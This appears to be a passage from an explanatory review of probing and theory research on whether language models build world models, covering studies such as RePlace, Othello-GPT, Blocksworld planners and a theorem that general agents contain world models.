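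In RePlace, the missing test matters more for some predicates than for others. The direction of the next object is very close to the action the model is about to write, so if the hidden state contains that direction, the model probably uses it. A probe can also partly read the later containers in the plan before the model acts on them, but the model might still work out each step afresh when it gets there. To find out, a researcher could change the hidden state so that the probe reads a different second container, and see whether the model goes there after its first stop.

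## What does the result imply for claims that language models have world models?

Earlier probing studies gave mixed evidence on whether language models represent the situations described in their input. Li, Nye and Andreas recovered the state of a described world, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues recovered the board from Othello-GPT, their small Othello model. Kim and Schuster, however, reported negative results with their boxes task. Li, Cao and Cheung argue that these results conflict only if we assume that every task needs the full world state.

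Li, Cao and Cheung think the successful probes looked for information that the models needed for their tasks. Predicting Othello moves requires the colours of the discs. Jin and Rinard probed a model trained on computer programs and found the positions of obstacles, which that model also needed. The same explanation fits the 2021 study, where the model generated the next instruction in a task about beakers, because it helps to know which beakers are empty. Li, Cao and Cheung think the model in Kim and Schuster's task did not need the object states.

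That last step is doubtful because the question in Kim and Schuster's text is what one box contains, so the model needs exactly the contents of that box. Getting them wrong means failing at the goal, which is different from leaving out facts the goal doesn't require. The explanation works better for the other boxes, where Tang and colleagues found the predicted pattern. The studies also probed different tokens, and some of the early success came from shortcuts in the data, so the needs of each task probably explain only part of the disagreement.

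### Does Othello-GPT know the board or only the legal moves?

Othello-GPT is the best-known evidence that a network can build a world model just by learning to predict what comes next. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions. The researchers trained one probe for each of the 64 squares to classify that square as black, white or empty. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that the probes had an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% on an untrained network.

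In Othello, a player may place a disc on an empty square only if doing so traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of their own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li, Cao and Cheung object that the list of legal moves is enough to work out most of the board. If they are right, probing Othello-GPT can't distinguish a general picture of the board from a goal-oriented one.

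Late in a game, however, the list of legal moves can't contain that much information. With ten empty squares left, there are at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists. The 54 discs have $2^{54}$ possible colourings, or about 18 quadrillion. The rules make many of those unreachable, but far more than 1,024 remain.

A model that only predicts legal moves also doesn't need the colour of every disc. Whether a move is legal depends only on the squares in line with it. Once a disc's row, column and diagonals are all full, no future move can be in line with it, so its colour can't affect which moves are legal, now or later. The colour still counts towards the final score, but the model doesn't have to predict the score.

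A researcher could run the probes on these locked discs alone. If the probes decoded them as accurately as other discs, the hidden states would contain more of the board than the task needs. That would be good evidence that the model keeps a full record of the world state. If accuracy fell once a disc was locked, the model would seem to be dropping facts it no longer needed.

Locked discs can't distinguish a dynamics-preserving abstraction from a policy-preserving one, because both can ignore them. Telling the two apart requires discs that affect later moves but not the current list of legal moves. Suppose a move traps discs in both its row and its column. If one disc in the row had the other colour, the row might trap nothing, but the move would still be legal because of the column. If the change doesn't affect whether any other move is legal, the list stays the same, but the move would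 flip different discs and lead to a different board.

A weaker version of the objection remains. A network has to work out the colours of many discs before it can work out which moves are legal, and a probe may be reading that intermediate step. The colours would then be facts that the model needs for its task, even though nobody could reconstruct them from the list of legal moves. So the published Othello probes still don't show that a model records facts it doesn't need for its task.

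Yuan and Søgaard extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on nearly 24 million artificial games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. The researchers looked for a linear map that would turn one model's hidden states into another's, rather than probing for disc colours. The match was often close, reaching a cosine similarity of 93.1% for GPT-2 and Bart, where 100% means the vectors point in the same direction. They also found that the models represented neighbouring squares similarly. They consider these results stronger evidence for a world model than the original probes.

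The close match between models is good evidence that they learn similar things, but they could all have learned the same goal-oriented facts. The models compared were each trained on only 20,000 games, and 27% to 38% of their moves on artificial games were still illegal, so such close matches evidently don't require an accurate grasp of the board. Evidence that a model knows which squares are neighbours also doesn't show whether it tracks the discs, because the board's layout is fixed.

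### A second study of fine-tuned planners

Emami and colleagues ran the closest independent test of the 2024 finding. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B to write complete plans for two standard planning problems. In Blocksworld, a robot arm builds a stack of blocks, and in Logistics, an aeroplane carries packages between cities. They stopped each plan at a random step, added each possible next action in turn, and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the added action's tokens.

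The probes distinguished valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, with F1 scores near 1.0 from the middle layers upwards. They were less consistent on facts about the state. They detected whether the robot arm was empty, but did badly at identifying which block was on top of which. In Logistics, they scored lowest on package locations.

This resembles the RePlace result, where object locations were also hard to recover, but the explanation can't be quite the same. The goal is a particular stack in Blocksworld and packages in particular places in Logistics, so tracking object locations was useful for both tasks. Emami and colleagues suggest that label imbalance may be responsible. The arm is empty about half the time, whereas most statements of the form "this block is on that one" are false, and rare facts are harder for probes to learn.

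They also trained some models on optimal plans and others on random walks, which are sequences of random valid actions whose last state serves as the goal. For each test plan, they checked whether the model gave every valid next action a higher probability than every invalid one. Models trained on random walks did so in about 81% of plans, compared with about 9% for models trained on optimal plans.

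These figures need not contradict the control experiment in RePlace, in which random moves did not improve the recovery of general facts, because the two experiments measured different things. Li, Cao and Cheung probed hidden states for facts such as object locations, while the 81% and 9% come from the probabilities that the models gave to actions. A model trained on random walks has learned that any valid action may come next, so it spreads its probability over all of them. A model trained on optimal plans has learned to put nearly all of its probability on one action, and its training does little to constrain how it ranks the rest. Probes scored near 1.0 on the models trained on optimal plans too, which indicates that these models still encode which actions are valid.

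Emami and colleagues show state probes only for models trained on random walks, so we can't tell from their results whether random walks lead to a more complete representation of the state. A test would compare probes for object locations after each kind of training.

Ranking valid actions well didn't make the models better planners. The researchers trained them on problems with three to five blocks and tested them on problems with six to ten. The models trained on ordinary random walks reached none of their goals, while those trained on optimal plans reached 59% of theirs with six blocks and 6% with ten.

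### Must a capable agent know how its world works?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that seems to support the opposite conclusion. It considers an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions in a world with finitely many states. The agent can get from any state to any other and can see the current state. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most $\delta$ for goals up to depth $n$ if, for each of these goals, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

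Theorem 1 says that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can estimate the world's transition probabilities. Writing $T$ for the true probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ and $\hat{T}$ for the estimate, the error for $n > 1$ is at most

$$|\hat{T} - T| \le \sqrt{\frac{2T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an optimal agent and a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 at depth 51 and 0.05 at depth 201. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the bound at depth 201 rises to about 0.07.

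The proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose we want to know how often action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$. We give the agent a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. Both require it to take $a$ in $s$ twenty times, but in one the result must be $s'$ at most $k$ times, and in the other more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of them, and a competent agent picks the more likely one. We then raise $k$ until the agent's choice changes. If it changes when $k$ is around 7, the probability is roughly 7/20, or 0.35.

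Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only goals they must achieve with their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices give no useful bound on any transition probability. An agent that never has to plan more than one step ahead therefore doesn't need a model of how its world works.

The theorems and the RePlace probes don't contradict each other, because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Theorem 1 is about the environment's dynamics and uses the agent's choices across many goals. The probes looked for the current state of the environment in a single hidden state, while the model pursued one goal. In RePlace, grabbing an object always moves it from the container to the agent's hands, so a model can store that rule in its weights, but the coat's location changes from prompt to prompt. A low score for object locations means that the probe can't read the coat's location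 from the last hidden state. The model could still know exactly what would happen if the agent grabbed the coat.

Li, Cao and Cheung infer from this low score that the information needed to derive the dynamics is mostly missing. That goes too far. Without the locations, nobody could predict the next full state from that hidden state alone, but the model may still have learned the rules.

The goals in RePlace also change from prompt to prompt. In the worked example the coat is irrelevant because it is already in the right place, but another problem might require moving it, and the fine-tuned models usually solve such problems. Someone who watched a model solve thousands of them could work out what grabbing and putting do to any object, even if each hidden state encoded only the information needed for the goal in its prompt.

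However, Theorem 1 doesn't prove that these particular models have learned the dynamics. Every action in RePlace has a fixed result, so $T$ is always 0 or 1 and the formula gives an error of zero, but only if $\delta$ is below 1 for all the goals it covers. An agent that always writes the same plan for a given problem will therefore either always reach the goal or never reach it. A single failure on an achievable goal makes $\delta$ equal to 1, and Llama 2 13B failed on about 12% of problems after fine-tuning. Perfect reliability may not be necessary in practice. In an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals but did well on average. Giving a fine-tuned RePlace model either-or goals of this kind would test whether it has learned the dynamics more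 directly than probing for locations does.

The theorem assumes that an agent acts deterministically and observes the full state of its environment. These assumptions fit language models poorly, since models often choose their words partly at random and a text may describe only part of a situation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions for agents with $\delta$ below one half. However, the goals in its proof still refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

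### Training a model to predict the next state

Li, Cao and Cheung wrote that fine-tuning on many kinds of question about a situation might push a model to capture the situation's dynamics, while fine-tuning only on counting might not. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the dynamics directly. They collected tens of thousands of records of GPT-4o acting in text environments and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to predict how the environment would respond to each action.

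The fine-tuned model predicted the response word for word 99.87% of the time in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and 98.60% of the time in SciWorld, which simulates science experiments. In TextWorld, the game generator behind the Cook dataset, it scored 70.60%, although this measure counts a correct paraphrase as an error. The best prompted model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples, scored 77.04%, 73.08% and 49.12%, respectively.

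The predictions also held up over many steps. The researchers let agents act inside the fine-tuned model as if it were the real environment, then replayed the same actions in the real one. In the three environments, these replays succeeded on average 91% to 96% as often as agents acting directly in the real environment. The figure was 67% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site with much more varied responses.

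The variety of the training data also mattered. When the model was trained only on GPT-4o's behaviour in SciWorld, the replayed plans of a weaker agent, GPT-4o mini, succeeded 49% as often as its direct attempts. When the model was trained on records from four agents, the figure was 81%.

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a language model the dynamics of a text world when the training task rewards learning them. The narrow representations in RePlace result from training on plans and can't reflect a general limit of fine-tuning. But *From Word to World* did not probe hidden states, and a model that predicts responses might also keep only part of the state at the last token. For example, to predict what happens when an agent opens a drawer, it needs only the contents of that drawer.

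### Information that a model has but doesn't use

A model may also represent its situation accurately but fail to use that representation. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words such as "city" and "ink" to the cells of a grid and gave models a long random walk over it, written as a list of words. The models' hidden states came to reflect the grid's layout, with similar vectors for neighbouring cells. The researchers then gave the models examples of a simple rule, such as moving two cells down, and asked them to apply it to a new word.

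Four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters mostly failed. On the four-by-four grid they got about 40% right, although some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates. They could evidently learn the rule, but not apply it to a layout they had inferred themselves. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason in writing before they answer, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

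Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if a researcher can decode it but the model doesn't use it for the task. Whether the model uses it may depend on how the prompt presents the task. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* argues, as its title indicates, that solved examples can get models to use what they have represented.

### Which claims does this affect?

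The 2024 finding most directly weakens the argument that if a probe can read some facts about a situation, the model must have a general picture of it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) makes a strong form of this argument, calling Othello-GPT the cleanest demonstration that language models contain world models and concluding that their internal representations are "far richer than their token-level objective requires". But predicting Othello moves requires little beyond the colours of the discs. In RePlace, where planning doesn't require most object locations, the probes found little trace of them at the last token.

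The finding also weakens the opposite argument, that a model has no grasp of a situation if probes can't recover all of it. The fine-tuned models solved most of their planning problems even though the probes could recover little of the full world state from the last token. Li, Cao and Cheung warn against both arguments.

The result also gives a reason to expect models to have difficulty when a task changes, since facts that were useless for the old goal may be essential for the new one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen et al., 2024) found this kind of fragility in models for games, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on existing tests for world models, but new tests showed that their world models were much less coherent than they had seemed. The models could also fail at tasks only slightly different from ones they did well.

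RePlace has little bearing on claims about the dynamics. It doesn't show that the models haven't learned the rules of their world, and it doesn't conflict with the proof that sufficiently general agents must have learned them. RePlace tested whether a model keeps track of a situation it has just read about, so it also has no bearing on facts from pre-training that stay the same across prompts. *From Tokens to States* cites such facts, including the locations of real cities, as further evidence of world models.
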